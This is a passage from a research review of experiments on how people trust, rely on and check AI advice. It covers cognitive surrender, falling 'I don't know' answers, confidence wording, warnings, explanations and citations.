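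The lack of a significant difference is weak evidence that the LLM had no effect. The 95% interval for the difference between LLM advice and no advice, calculated from the reported test statistic, runs from roughly £10 less to £1 more, so the advice could still have modestly reduced giving. The experiment also compared group averages, so it does not show whether the people who trusted their adviser most were the ones who changed their minds.

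### When trust does predict reliance

Srinivasan and Thomason tracked each person's trust from problem to problem and found a strong link between trust and reliance. Each participant solved 30 problems with an AI's help. For each problem, they answered alone, saw the AI's answer and its confidence as a percentage, and then gave a final answer. They then learned the correct answer and rated from 0 to 10 how much they trusted the AI to help them. The researchers compared each rating with what the person did on the next problem, using only problems where the person's initial answer differed from the AI's.

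Graduates answered school science questions with two options, and medical doctors chose among four diagnoses for invented patients. The researchers simulated the AI, which let them set how often it was right. One version was right 71% of the time and stated its confidence accurately, and an overconfident version was right 64% of the time.

Higher trust was associated with more switching to the AI's answer (correlations of 0.80 to 0.95, depending on the task and the version of the AI). Doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high, compared with 8% when it was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40% otherwise. Higher trust thus meant accepting more wrong diagnoses but rejecting fewer correct ones. In Guo and colleagues' terms, trust was related to how often people followed the AI, but there is little sign that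 it helped them follow it in the right cases.

The correlations make the link between trust and switching look stronger than it is, because Srinivasan and Thomason averaged the switching rate at each level of trust before calculating them. Suppose half of all decisions are made at a trust level of 3, where people switch 40% of the time, and half at a level of 7, where they switch 60% of the time. Trust then has a correlation of 1 with the average switching rates, but only 0.2 with the individual decisions. The doctors' error rates better indicate how much trust mattered.

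The researchers also did not set anyone's trust at random. A doctor's lack of confidence could lead them both to trust the AI more and to switch more often.

### Why the findings differ

One reason is that the studies measured different attitudes. Musso and Kappes compared people's behaviour with their views of AI in general or their preference between two kinds of adviser. Srinivasan and Thomason asked people about one assistant immediately after showing them how it had performed, then looked at their next decision. Attitudes generally predict behaviour better when both concern the same object and moment. A person can be wary of AI in general and still trust an assistant that has just been right five times in a row.

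Participants also had different information for judging the advice. The simulated assistant gave an answer and a percentage without reasons, so participants who disagreed with it had little to rely on except their trust in it. The chatbot in the index-fund experiment could argue for its choice. People's opinion of the source should matter less when they can weigh the content of the advice. This explanation fits most of the evidence, but Musso and Kappes's participants were given a recommended amount, and distrust made no difference to them either.

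Whether advice is optional probably matters most outside the laboratory. In the City St George's experiment that measured it, distrust clearly affected which adviser people chose but had little effect after the advice arrived. Most experiments give everyone advice, so they can't detect the effect on choice. In ordinary life, someone who distrusts chatbots may never ask one, which is consistent with KFF's finding that people who ask AI about their health are far more likely to trust it than people who don't. Distrust may therefore protect people from bad advice, and deprive them of good advice, mainly by stopping them from asking. It gives less protection to someone who asks anyway, or who gets an AI's answer at the top of a web search without asking for one.

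The effect of stakes is less clear. The American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI and What Policymakers Should Know* summarises a meta-analysis in which people preferred human advice when they had to decide whether to follow it, but rated AI advice just as highly when they only judged it as bystanders. They were also more open to AI advice when little was at stake. The Erb Institute's *Will people take advice from AI to make important decisions?* describes a study in which people changed their judgements more in response to a human expert than to an AI, in both a health and a finance scenario. The gap was wider in the health scenario because the human expert had more influence there, while the AI had about the same influence in both. Participants also trusted medical professionals more than financial ones.

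Musso and Kappes's participants also had to act on the advice, and they showed no such preference for human advice. But the stakes in scenarios are usually large and imaginary, while those in the investment games were real and presumably small. We can learn little from either about how a person decides about actual surgery. The studies also differ in several of these respects at once, so comparing them cannot isolate a single cause.

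A rating of the adviser may miss other ways that trust matters. Trust predicts cognitive surrender, Shaw and Nave's term for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. It also changes with how a model communicates, since warnings can lower trust and agreeing with the user can raise it.

### Adjusting the assistant to the user's trust

If a person's current trust predicts which error they are about to make, an assistant could try to prevent that error. Srinivasan and Thomason tested this with the same two tasks and 20 or 30 people in each condition. When a participant's last trust rating was 4 or lower, the assistant added three or four sentences supporting its answer. When the rating was above 8, it gave reasons why its answer might be wrong, such as another illness that fits the symptoms. Other participants saw the same kinds of explanation every time, or never.

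The table shows the changes compared with giving no explanations, for problems where the person disagreed with the AI and had low or high trust. Total error is the sum of the overreliance and underreliance rates.

| | Supporting explanation, low trust | Counter-explanation, high trust |
|---|---|---|
| Error it was meant to reduce | Underreliance: down 13–31% | Overreliance: down 10–23% |
| Total error | Down 9–38% | Down 19–36% |
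| Accuracy of final decisions | Up 10–19% | Up 8–20% |

The gains from counter-explanations were smaller when all disagreements were counted, regardless of the level of trust. Using both kinds of explanation with the same person worked better than using either alone.

Always showing explanations was less useful and sometimes harmful. Constant supporting explanations made the doctors' decisions less accurate. Constant counter-explanations from the overconfident AI left high-trust participants worse off than no counter-explanations did. Srinivasan and Thomason suspect that people who always saw supporting explanations stopped believing them after seeing many misleading ones, since the assistant also defended its wrong answers.

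Some of the benefit may have come from slowing people down. Participants who received a supporting explanation had to wait 15 seconds before they could give a final answer. In a separate experiment, a forced 10-second pause after the advice, with no explanation, reduced overreliance among people with high trust. A message that the AI was "thinking", which delayed the advice by 10 seconds, did not help people with low trust. Delay alone therefore accounts better for the results at high trust than for those at low trust.

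The comparisons also have a statistical weakness, because an explanation may change how much a person trusts the assistant afterwards, and so which later problems count as "low trust". The low-trust cases in the two conditions may then involve different people, even though the researchers assigned everyone at random.

The thresholds suit an assistant that is often wrong. A trust rating of 9 is probably too high for an assistant that is right 71% of the time, but it may be appropriate for one that is right 95% of the time. The more accurate assistant would mostly be attaching reasons for doubt to correct answers. Adapting to trust therefore requires knowing the assistant's accuracy as well as the user's attitude.

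Srinivasan and Thomason report that the approach also worked with a real LLM in place of the simulation. But all of these experiments relied on participants to rate their trust after every problem, with the correct answer in front of them. The researchers could not reliably detect low or high trust from the interaction alone, with either simple rules or trained models. A chatbot using this approach would therefore have to keep asking users how much they trusted it, and most would answer without knowing whether its last answer was right.

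## Why people accept answers without checking them

Users who never learn whether a chatbot's last answer was right can still check its next one. For many questions this takes seconds, yet people often skip it. Once they have a ready-made answer, they only have to agree with it instead of working one out themselves or giving up.

### What a ready answer changes

*Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026), a simulation study, reduces the user's choice to three options: solve the problem alone, accept the AI's answer, or use the answer but verify it, which takes effort. Checking is roughly worthwhile if the chance of an error, times the chance of catching it, times the harm it would do, outweighs the effort of checking. Suppose one answer in ten is wrong, the user would catch half the errors, and an error costs £20. A check then saves £1 on average, so it is sensible to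 skip one that takes half an hour.

Users rarely know how often a model is wrong, and many seem to judge this by how its answers read. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) describes earlier research in which people who mainly used a chatbot were more confident even when their accuracy was low. Several called it more reliable than a web search because its answers "sounded reasonable".

An experiment in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the text around an answer affects whether people accept it. An LLM contradicted students on a question they had answered correctly with an average confidence of 95%. 17% switched to the wrong answer when the LLM only displayed a line naming it as correct, and 42% switched when the LLM argued for it in a text conversation. The conversation added both arguments and fluency, so the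 experiment doesn't show how much each contributed.

An answer can also replace the person's own attempt. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) ran randomised trials with 1,222 people on tasks such as arithmetic and reading comprehension. After about ten minutes of AI help, people who lost access to it did worse and gave up more often than people who had never had it. Someone who gives up sooner has less of their own work to compare an answer with, though the trials did not measure whether people checked answers.

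People may also mistake the chatbot's knowledge for their own. Earlier research found that searching the internet led people to overrate how well they could explain things. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) suggest in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* that using AI has a similar effect.

### Automation bias, offloading and surrender

Since the 1990s, psychologists have called part of this behavior automation bias, the tendency to make errors by relying on an automated aid instead of looking for other evidence. A person may follow a wrong recommendation despite evidence against it (an error of commission) or miss a problem because the machine did not point it out (an error of omission). The man with double vision, who already suspected a stroke, came close to making an error of omission.

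Cognitive offloading means giving a specific mental task to a tool, such as a sum to a calculator, while still thinking about the problem. It can happen without any error.

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, introduced the term cognitive surrender for adopting an AI's output with minimal scrutiny, as if it were one's own judgement. Someone who has a chatbot add up their expenses and then decides which ones to claim is offloading the arithmetic, whereas someone who asks which to claim and follows the answer without another thought is surrendering. The chatbot may be right in both cases, since the distinction depends on how much the person thinks about its answer.

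Shaw and Nave explain surrender with Tri-System Theory. Many psychologists distinguish fast intuition (System 1) from slow deliberation (System 2). An intuitive answer comes first, and a sense of doubt or conflict may then prompt the person to deliberate. The theory adds a System 3, "artificial cognition", for reasoning that software does. In offloading, the person deliberates about the software's output. In surrender, a fluent and confident answer weakens the doubt that would have prompted deliberation, and the person adopts the answer.

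It is debatable whether software should count as a separate system of thinking, since a confident friend can also give someone an answer that stops them thinking. Shaw and Nave in effect reply that AI differs because it is automated and interactive, and takes over reasoning on a scale that earlier tools did not. Their experimental results don't depend on whether AI counts as a separate system.

### Puzzles with an unreliable chatbot

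Shaw and Nave ran three preregistered experiments, meaning they recorded their hypotheses before collecting data. They used puzzles from the Cognitive Reflection Test, which invite a quick wrong answer. The pooled analysis covers 1,372 people and 9,593 puzzle attempts. In the best-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. The right answer is 5 cents.

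In the first experiment, 121 people solved seven puzzles alone and 238 could consult a chatbot built on GPT-4o whenever they liked. Hidden instructions made the chatbot randomly give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short explanation. People with access to the chatbot opened it on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed right answers 92.7% of the time and wrong ones 79.8% of the time.

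People working alone solved 45.8% of the puzzles. With the chatbot available, they solved 71.0% when its answer was right, about 25 points more than alone, and 31.5% when it was wrong, about 14 points less (the paper's summary gives 15).

The 79.8% figure overstates how often the chatbot misled people, because many would have given the same wrong answers without it. Wrong advice lowered accuracy by 14.3 points over all puzzles, but people consulted the chatbot on only 52.8% of them. If it had no effect on the rest, it lowered accuracy by about 27 points where people did consult it. By this rough estimate, people followed about 80 of every 100 wrong answers they received, but only about 27 of those made them miss a puzzle they would otherwise have solved.

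The second experiment gave 228 of its 485 participants only 30 seconds per puzzle. Shaw and Nave expected this to increase reliance on the chatbot, but people under time pressure opened the chat slightly less often (on 49.9% of puzzles, compared with 53.9%) and followed wrong answers about as often (72.3%, compared with 74.6%). When people solved a puzzle without the chatbot, time pressure reduced accuracy from 46.9% to 32.6%. Under time pressure, people who used the chatbot at least twice got 71.3% of puzzles right when its answer was correct, but only 12.1% when it was wrong. Correct advice therefore more than made up for the lack of time, at least for people who chose to use the chatbot.

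In the third experiment, with 450 people, about half earned 20 cents for each correct answer, plus an entry in a $20 lottery, and were told after every puzzle whether they had been right. These participants rejected the chatbot's wrong answers 42.3% of the time, against 20.0% in the control group. They also followed its right answers slightly more often (92.2% against 87.6%), so they had not just become suspicious of everything. Payment and feedback were changed together, so the experiment cannot show which mattered.

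| Puzzles solved correctly | First experiment | Third experiment, control group | Third experiment, payment and feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| No chatbot | 45.8% | 42.4% | 64.2% |
| Chatbot available and right | 71.0% | 68.5% | 81.0% |
| Chatbot available and wrong | 31.5% | 30.7% | 45.5% |

Payment and feedback raised accuracy by about 15 points when people had a wrong chatbot and by about 22 points when they had no chatbot. Wrong advice therefore did no less harm with payment and feedback. Compared with working alone, it lowered accuracy by 19 points with them and by 12 points without them. People may have overridden the chatbot more often largely because they were solving more puzzles themselves.

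In the pooled data, people followed 73.2% of the wrong answers they received, overrode 19.7% and got the puzzle right, and overrode the remaining 7.1% but still got it wrong. Shaw and Nave classify following a wrong answer as surrender, and overriding it to get the puzzle right as offloading. These labels imply something about how much people thought, which the data do not show. Someone who worked on the bat-and-ball puzzle for a minute, arrived at 10 cents and then saw the chatbot give the same answer would count as having surrendered.

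Trust in AI was the most consistent predictor of who followed wrong answers. The odds of surrender rather than offloading were about four times as high for each additional standard deviation of trust. The odds fell by more than half with each additional standard deviation of fluid intelligence (the ability to solve unfamiliar problems) or of need for cognition (enjoyment of effortful thinking). But participants rated their trust after the puzzles, so following the chatbot may have raised their trust as well as resulted from it. People with high fluid intelligence may also have rejected wrong answers because they had solved the puzzle themselves, rather than because they were more inclined to check.

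### Fewer people say "I don't know"

The puzzle experiments recorded whether people were right or wrong, but not whether they would rather have given no answer. Marcoccia and colleagues studied this in five experiments with 3,132 people, who could always decline to answer. The researchers asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's kit in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and chose an LLM, Step 3.5 Flash, that almost always got them wrong.

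In the first experiment, people declined 36% of the time without AI and 6% of the time when they could consult it. The AI had failed to respond to about a tenth of requests, so the researchers repeated the experiment with stored answers. The rates were then 44% without AI and 3% with access to it.

The other three experiments also varied whether money was at stake. Some participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. In the last experiment, the advice appeared automatically, so participants had no control over whether they saw it.

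| Without AI → with AI | Declined, no money | Declined, money at stake | Correct, no money | Correct, money at stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice on request, confidence rated | 17% → 1% | 21% → 2% | 28% → 10% | 33% → 17% |
| Advice on request, payment rule repeated | 32% → 2% | 41% → 8% | 28% → 11% | 27% → 16% |
| Advice shown automatically | 35% → 1% | 39% → 7% | 27% → 7% | 27% → 14% |

People with AI answered more questions but got fewer right, so the advice must have replaced some correct answers as well as answering questions people would otherwise have skipped. Some of the replaced answers were probably lucky guesses, because the scoring was lenient. For example, "a car" counted as correct for the vehicle one character drives, and "green" for the colour of a cartoon turtle.

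By the same scoring rules, one of the 18 stored AI answers was acceptable (a green turtle), and a second may have been (a white football kit with blue trim). Someone who copied the AI every time would therefore have scored between 6% and 11%. With no money at stake, participants scored between 7% and 11%, so they must have copied nearly every answer.

Only one of the five experiments measured confidence. When no money was at stake, confidence averaged 29.6 out of 100 among people without AI and 75.9 among people with it. Putting money at stake raised the average to 37.7 among people without AI but made no reliable difference among people with it (73.5).

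Money changed how people used the advice. In the two experiments where they had to request it, money reduced the average number of questions on which they did so from 5.44 to 4.93 and from 5.27 to 4.53. It also raised their accuracy by 5 to 7 percentage points in all three experiments, including the one in which they could not avoid the advice. But they remained much less accurate than people without AI and still rarely declined to answer. None of the experiments showed any sign that AI weakened the effect of money on declining, as the researchers had predicted it would.

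### When following is reasonable

The fall in "I don't know" answers may have been sensible delegation to a tool that participants expected to be reliable. Marcoccia and colleagues rule this out because the advice was usually wrong, but nobody told participants that this AI was bad at film trivia. When the researchers tested leading models on the questions, all of them failed on the hardest one but often got the others right. Someone who expected the AI to be right 80% of the time would expect to gain 6 cents by giving its answer and nothing by declining to answer. When no money was at stake, a wrong answer carried no penalty.

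The same objection applies to the puzzles, which a current chatbot would solve easily if nobody had told it to fail. In the first experiment, the chatbot was wrong half the time, but people with access to it still averaged about 51% correct, compared with 46% for people working alone. If people had behaved the same way regardless of the chatbot's accuracy, access would have helped them whenever it was right more than about 36% of the time. At 95% accuracy, they would have solved about 69% of the puzzles, and most of their remaining errors would have come from not asking the chatbot.

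Shaw and Nave accept much of this. They write that surrender is "not inherently irrational" and may be the best policy where an AI is statistically better. Shaw told Dolan (2026), in *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to "cognitive surrender," study finds*, that the experiments demonstrate the phenomenon cleanly but do not fully describe everyday AI use.

When an adviser is closer to what users expect, they can lose more correct decisions by rejecting right advice than by accepting wrong advice. In the used-car experiment by Mishra and colleagues, the AI was right 75% of the time. Participants who saw only its verdict lost about 24 correct decisions in every 100 by rejecting right advice and about 14 by accepting wrong advice.

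How far accuracy fell depended on how often the researchers made the AI wrong, so the falls are weak evidence about whether chatbots make people's decisions worse in ordinary use. The drop in "I don't know" answers also does not show poor judgement by itself. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested whether the drop would be as large with an AI that is usually right.

The findings on confidence are more convincing. High confidence in film answers could be reasonable for someone who expects the AI to know them. But the puzzle answers were easy to check, and in Shaw and Nave's third experiment people were about as confident when the chatbot was wrong as when it was right. Answers given with more confidence were still more often correct. But if people feel equally sure with good and bad advice, they have little basis for deciding which answers to check, even if asking the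 chatbot was sensible.

Paying people to be right also made them consult the AI less, which should not have happened if they had followed it only because they thought it knew better. Some evidently had knowledge they had not used or could have made more effort. This shows that people can scrutinise answers more than they do, but it doesn't show that they were foolish not to, since they may have had good reason to hold back when nothing was at stake.

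Shaw and Nave's third experiment was also meant to test whether people defer to the AI because they think it is accurate. If so, seeing its errors should make them defer less. Seeing errors did reduce deference, but only partly, and people had only seven puzzles to learn from. Jones and colleagues tested this more directly, but they used different questions and an LLM instructed to argue for assigned answers, so their study is not a replication. Students discussed five reasoning questions with the LLM, which was right on all, half or none of the first four. On the fifth, a question the students were unsure about, the LLM always disagreed with them.

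When students learned the correct answer after each conversation, 95% adopted the fifth answer from an adviser that had always been right, compared with 80% for one that had been right half the time and 61% for one that had always been wrong. Without this feedback, the figures were 90%, 88% and 89%, respectively.

Another experiment randomly assigned students to receive feedback or not. At the end, the adviser argued against a correct answer that the student felt sure of. Among students who had received feedback, 67% gave in to the adviser that had always been right and 21% to the one that had always been wrong. Among those who hadn't, 38% gave in to the adviser that had always been right and 48% to the other, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

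These results fit the view that people follow an AI because they expect it to be right, and stop following it when they see that it's wrong. They fit less well with the idea that people stop evaluating its advice altogether. But the 61% is hard to justify, because after the adviser had been wrong four times out of four, doing the opposite of what it recommended was the better choice.

Students' reliance on the adviser started high, although Jones and colleagues had expected them to be wary until it proved reliable. Feedback mainly reduced reliance when the adviser was wrong. The instructions had warned students that the adviser might not always be correct and told them to think critically. Without feedback, students rated the always-wrong adviser as somewhat more error-prone than the always-right one, but they followed both equally often.

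## How stated confidence, warnings and sources change reliance

Outside the laboratory, people rarely learn whether an answer was right, so they have to judge it by signals such as how sure it sounds, whether a warning appears below it, and what reasons or links it includes. These signals help only if they differ between right and wrong answers and readers respond to the difference.

Suppose a chatbot correctly answers 70 of every 100 questions about mixing medicines. If it answers all 100 in the same tone, the reader can't tell which 30 answers are wrong. Adding "I'm 70% sure" to every answer would make its confidence perfectly calibrated, but wouldn't help the reader find the 30. To do that, the chatbot would have to express more confidence in the answers that are more likely to be right. The reader would then have to understand low confidence as a reason for doubt and act on it, for example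 by asking a pharmacist. Researchers have found failures at each of these steps.

### Putting doubt into words

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, studied what happens when a chatbot expresses uncertainty in words. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) report in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* that opening with "I'm not sure, but..." reduced reliance on wrong answers, while the impersonal "there is an uncertainty, but..." was less effective.

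Small changes of wording also affect how often people rely on an answer. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on answers that opened with "I'm not sure, maybe it's" 4% of the time, compared with 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's", 68% for "I'm fairly sure it's", 92% for "I'm quite sure it's" and 96% for "I am certain it's". These figures are all multiples of 4%, which suggests about 25 judgements per phrase, so the order of phrases with similar figures may be due to chance. But the 40-point gap between "pretty sure" and "quite sure" is probably larger than most writers would intend.

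Hedging helps only if a model hedges more when it is wrong. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou, 2025) tested this with three models from 2024: OpenAI's GPT-4o and a larger and a smaller version of Meta's Llama 3.1. Each model answered 7,494 multiple-choice exam questions in English, French, German, Japanese and Mandarin. Because models rarely express confidence in words unless asked, the prompts included examples of sure and unsure answers to imitate. The researchers then classified the models' expressions of confidence as weak, moderate or strong.

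Across the five languages, 15% of GPT-4o's strongly worded answers were wrong, compared with 39% for the larger Llama and 49% for the smaller one. These figures partly reflect how often each model was wrong overall. In English, GPT-4o got about 19% of all questions wrong but only 11% of those it answered in strong terms, so its strongly worded answers were somewhat more reliable. It worded 42% of its English answers strongly. A reader who checked only the other 58% would catch roughly three quarters of the errors, whereas checking the same number at random would catch 58% of them. The larger Llama got 33% of all questions wrong and 36% of those it answered in strong terms, so its strongly worded answers were no more reliable than its answers overall.

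In the second half of the study, Rathi and colleagues recruited 45 people who spoke English and French, 45 who spoke English and German, and 45 who spoke English and Japanese. Participants read a hard geography question and only the opening of a chatbot's reply, then chose whether to rely on the reply or look up the answer. They relied on strongly worded replies 66% of the time in English, 55% in French, 62% in German and 79% in Japanese.

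GPT-4o hedged much more in Japanese than in English, as Japanese speakers do, but the same people also relied on hedged replies more in Japanese. In a language where hedging is routine, a hedge is weaker evidence of doubt. By the researchers' calculation, the chance that a strongly worded GPT-4o answer is wrong and the reader relies on it anyway is about 7% in English and 12% in Japanese. The calculation multiplies error rates on exam questions by reliance rates on geography trivia, so it is only a rough guide. Current models make fewer errors than the three tested, but their wording may not distinguish the remaining errors any better.

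Most chatbot answers don't indicate how confident the model is. Rathi and colleagues note that people rely on plain statements even more than on strongly worded ones. Readers therefore seem to treat an answer that expresses no doubt as a confident one, although the model may be uncertain.

### What "85% confident" means to a reader

Readers disagree about what a chatbot's confidence percentage measures, even though it looks more exact than "fairly sure". For *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight regular AI users about such figures. Some took the percentage as the probability that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was accurate or that came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant the chatbot had already double-checked, and said, "So I wouldn't need to do that". Several switched between meanings during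 the interview.

Someone who reads 85% confidence as the chance that a medicine dose is right has good reason to check it, but a person who thinks it means the dose has already been checked will not.

In a survey of 1,000 American adults who used AI at least monthly, 79% said it would be important to know when a chatbot was not confident in its health or medical advice. But asking a chatbot how confident it was ranked among the least common ways they checked answers. They more often searched online or looked at the sources.

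Warren and colleagues then ran an experiment with 5,151 Americans. Each person saw one screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about a house plant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. The answer was right or wrong, and the wrong medical answer gave a starting dose five times too high. Some screenshots showed a high or low confidence label, the same label in a speech bubble, or a percentage (85% or 30%). Others showed source icons, alone or with a sentence expressing high or low confidence. The rest had no indicator.

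When people rated the accuracy of answers from 1 to 5, those with high stated confidence averaged 3.77 and those with low stated confidence averaged 3.62. The gap in ratings between right and wrong answers was equally small. Percentages had no detectably larger effect than labels, although a fall from 85% to 30% should matter a great deal to anyone who reads it as a probability.

The differences between types of indicator were also small, but they don't show which type informs people best, because Warren and colleagues compared the types by averaging over high and low confidence. A good indicator should raise trust in some answers and lower it in others, and averaging would partly cancel out the two effects.

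After the researchers revealed whether the answer was right, the indicators no longer affected trust. This is only weak evidence against them, because a confidence label adds little once the reader knows the truth. The chatbot's level of confidence still mattered, with trust falling by an average of 0.57 points after high-confidence answers and 0.41 points after low-confidence ones. A company that overstates its chatbot's confidence may gain a little trust at first and lose more when users discover an error. However, the participants only rated a screenshot and did not have to decide whether to take the drug.

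### Marking the doubtful parts

A single confidence figure for a whole answer can hide one doubtful sentence among several sound ones. Villavicencio and colleagues tested whether marking confidence in more detail helps. They gave eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions to 192 people, nearly all graduates without medical jobs. GPT-4o mini had written the answers in advance, and half were wrong. Participants could open links in the answer or search Google before deciding.

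One group saw only the answers, and a second also saw one uncertainty score for each whole answer. A third saw a diagram that split the answer into a main claim and the arguments for and against it, each with its own percentage. The fourth saw words shaded in red, darker where the model had given the word a lower probability as it wrote.

The shaded words made people agree with the model more often, on 73% of questions compared with 67% without any marking. Agreement rose from 83% to 89% when the model was right and from 52% to 57% when it was wrong, so people got no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. (A table in the paper gives slightly different figures with the same pattern.) Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the shading provides "local reassurance". Perhaps readers assume the many unshaded words are safe. But a model's probability for a word is a poor measure of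 whether a statement is true. It may be low because another word with the same meaning would fit equally well, and it may be high for a false name that often appears in similar sentences.

People who saw the diagram agreed with the model about as often as those who saw no marking, but they checked other sources less. They opened links on 32% of questions, compared with 56%, and searched the web on 25%, compared with 34%. They were also less sure of their own answers (3.96 out of 5, compared with 4.25). They may have studied the diagram instead of looking elsewhere, but its percentages came from the same model as the answer, so they could not replace independent evidence.

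Accuracy was between 62% and 66% in all four groups, with no significant differences. The model's uncertainty scores may have been too poor to help, since the researchers deliberately left them unadjusted, even when they were overconfident. The questions were also hard to check. One participant reported careful web searches and great confidence in the results, but got half the questions wrong. The three displays differed in detail and in how they calculated and presented uncertainty, so the experiment can't show that detail itself caused the effects.

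### Warnings

A general warning such as "AI can make mistakes" appears under both right and wrong answers, so people can't use it to judge which answers to doubt. It can still make them warier of every answer or prompt them to check.

*Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2026) compared this one-line warning with much fuller information in an experiment with 500 American adults. One group of 116 people saw only the warning. The other 384 read cards describing either general risks of LLMs or risks specific to health, with example health conversations and explanations of what was wrong with them. Some of them also read how LLMs work. Everyone then looked at the same five health conversations, with replies from GPT-5.2, and answered questions about their trust.

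The cards lowered average trust from 3.13 to 2.73 on a five-point scale, a difference of 0.45 standard deviations. Health-specific cards lowered it more than general ones, while explaining how LLMs work had no clear additional effect. The cards did not clearly increase people's confidence in deciding when to use an LLM for health information, as the researchers had expected them to. Average confidence was 3.85 with the cards and 3.97 without them, a difference small enough to be due to chance. In their comments, many participants said they would verify important information, but they rarely said what they would verify or how.

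Greater confidence was not necessarily the right outcome for everyone. Among people who saw only the one-line warning, those who knew least about AI trusted it most and were surest about when to use it. The cards brought the less informed closer to the better informed, and becoming less sure is an improvement for someone whose certainty rests on a misunderstanding. The better informed became surer after reading the cards. These comparisons were exploratory, however, and the test of knowledge had only two questions.

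Lower trust is not necessarily an improvement either. Zhou and colleagues did not measure whether people followed right or wrong advice. One participant objected that the AI in the examples gave "substantially worse responses than any I have used". If the examples made current models look worse than they are, the cards may have reduced some overreliance but increased underreliance. The effect also depended on the task. The cards made people less comfortable using LLMs instead of ordinary web search for medical questions and for advice on living with an impairment, but people still preferred LLMs for emotional companionship.

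Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, measured both errors: following bad advice and rejecting good advice. They had 400 people answer two hard questions from a law-school admission test and estimate how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in two jars. Participants first answered alone, then saw advice from GPT-4o, which was good or bad about equally often. One group saw the plain advice. Another also saw a reminder to verify it, a third saw it with uncertain words highlighted, and a fourth saw the reasoning without the final answer.

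The table covers cases where the person and the model initially disagreed. "Unhelpful" advice includes advice that was no better than the person's own answer. For the jars, any noticeable move towards the advice counts as following it.

| | Law: followed helpful advice | Law: rejected unhelpful advice | Jars: followed helpful advice | Jars: rejected unhelpful advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain advice | 66% | 44% | 91% | 15% |
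| Reminder to verify | 71% | 56% | 91% | 22% |
| Highlighted words | 52% | 62% | 93% | 23% |
| Final answer withheld | 58% | 63% | 67% | 43% |

On the law questions, highlighting words and withholding the answer both led people to reject unhelpful advice more often. Both also seem to have made people follow helpful advice less often, though these drops of 14 and 8 points could be chance. For the jars, withholding the answer meant people had to do the last calculation themselves, and the share who followed helpful advice clearly fell, from 91% to 67%. With highlighting, fewer people adopted helpful advice completely (30%, compared with 47%).

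The simple reminder did best on the law questions, where both rates improved. The improvement was statistically significant when Bo and colleagues combined the two rates, but they found no such improvement for the jars. They also caution that people may learn to ignore a warning they see under every answer. A similar warning did little for the students Jones and colleagues studied.

None of the three changes significantly improved people's final answers in either task. People were also poor at recognizing their mistakes. On the law questions, their confidence rose more after wrong decisions about whether to follow the advice than after right ones.

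### Reasons and links

Chatbots usually give reasons for an answer without being asked. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* distinguishes plausible explanations, which people find coherent and understandable, from faithful ones, which reflect how the model reached its answer. A plausible explanation may be unfaithful, and a model can often write a plausible explanation for a wrong answer.

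In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) asked 308 people eight obscure factual questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Participants saw a chatbot's answer to each question, and half of these answers were wrong. Some answers came with an explanation, links to three sources, or both. The researchers had asked ChatGPT to write one explanation supporting the right answer to each question and another supporting the wrong one. Participants could open the links but not search the web, and nobody told them during the experiment whether an answer was right.

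| Share of people who agreed with the chatbot | Its answer was right | Its answer was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| With explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| With sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| With both | 79.9% | 76.9% |

When the chatbot gave only an answer, people agreed with it more often if it was wrong than if it was right. This is probably because the researchers had chosen questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong, so the chatbot's wrong answers often matched people's own guesses.

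Explanations increased agreement with both right and wrong answers. Sources increased agreement with right answers and reduced it with wrong ones, although people opened a link for only 22–28% of the answers that had them. If opening links explains the entire 10-point fall in agreement with wrong answers, then more than a third of the time, people who opened one must have rejected an answer they would otherwise have accepted. This is plausible because the links led to real, relevant and mostly accurate pages, which would often have contradicted the wrong answer. Outside the experiment, a model may repeat an error from the page it links to, so opening the link would confirm it.

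Explanations and sources also made people feel less need to check answers. Among people who saw a wrong answer, the share who wrote a follow-up question they would like to ask fell from 65% with neither feature to 26% with both. Their confidence in their own answers rose from 4.92 to 5.61 out of 7, although 77% of those shown both features had agreed with the wrong answer.

Kim and colleagues found that people relied less on wrong answers whose explanations contradicted themselves than on other wrong answers, with or without an explanation. One answer stated that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. Such contradictions appeared in three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers and in none of the 12 for right ones. The researchers did not deliberately add the contradictions, so other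 features of those three questions may have contributed to the lower reliance.

A contradiction is a good reason to reject an answer, but the lack of one is only slightly reassuring. Of these 24 explanations, 21 were consistent, but nine of those (43%) supported a wrong answer. Noticing contradictions also takes careful reading, and may take expertise if the answer is long or technical.

Citations can increase trust even when they are irrelevant. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people ask a chatbot ten questions of their choice. The answers came with no citations, one or five. Some participants got links to relevant web pages, while others got random links found for other people's questions. People trusted answers with random citations more than answers with none, but less than answers with relevant ones. Five citations did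 not increase trust more than one did.

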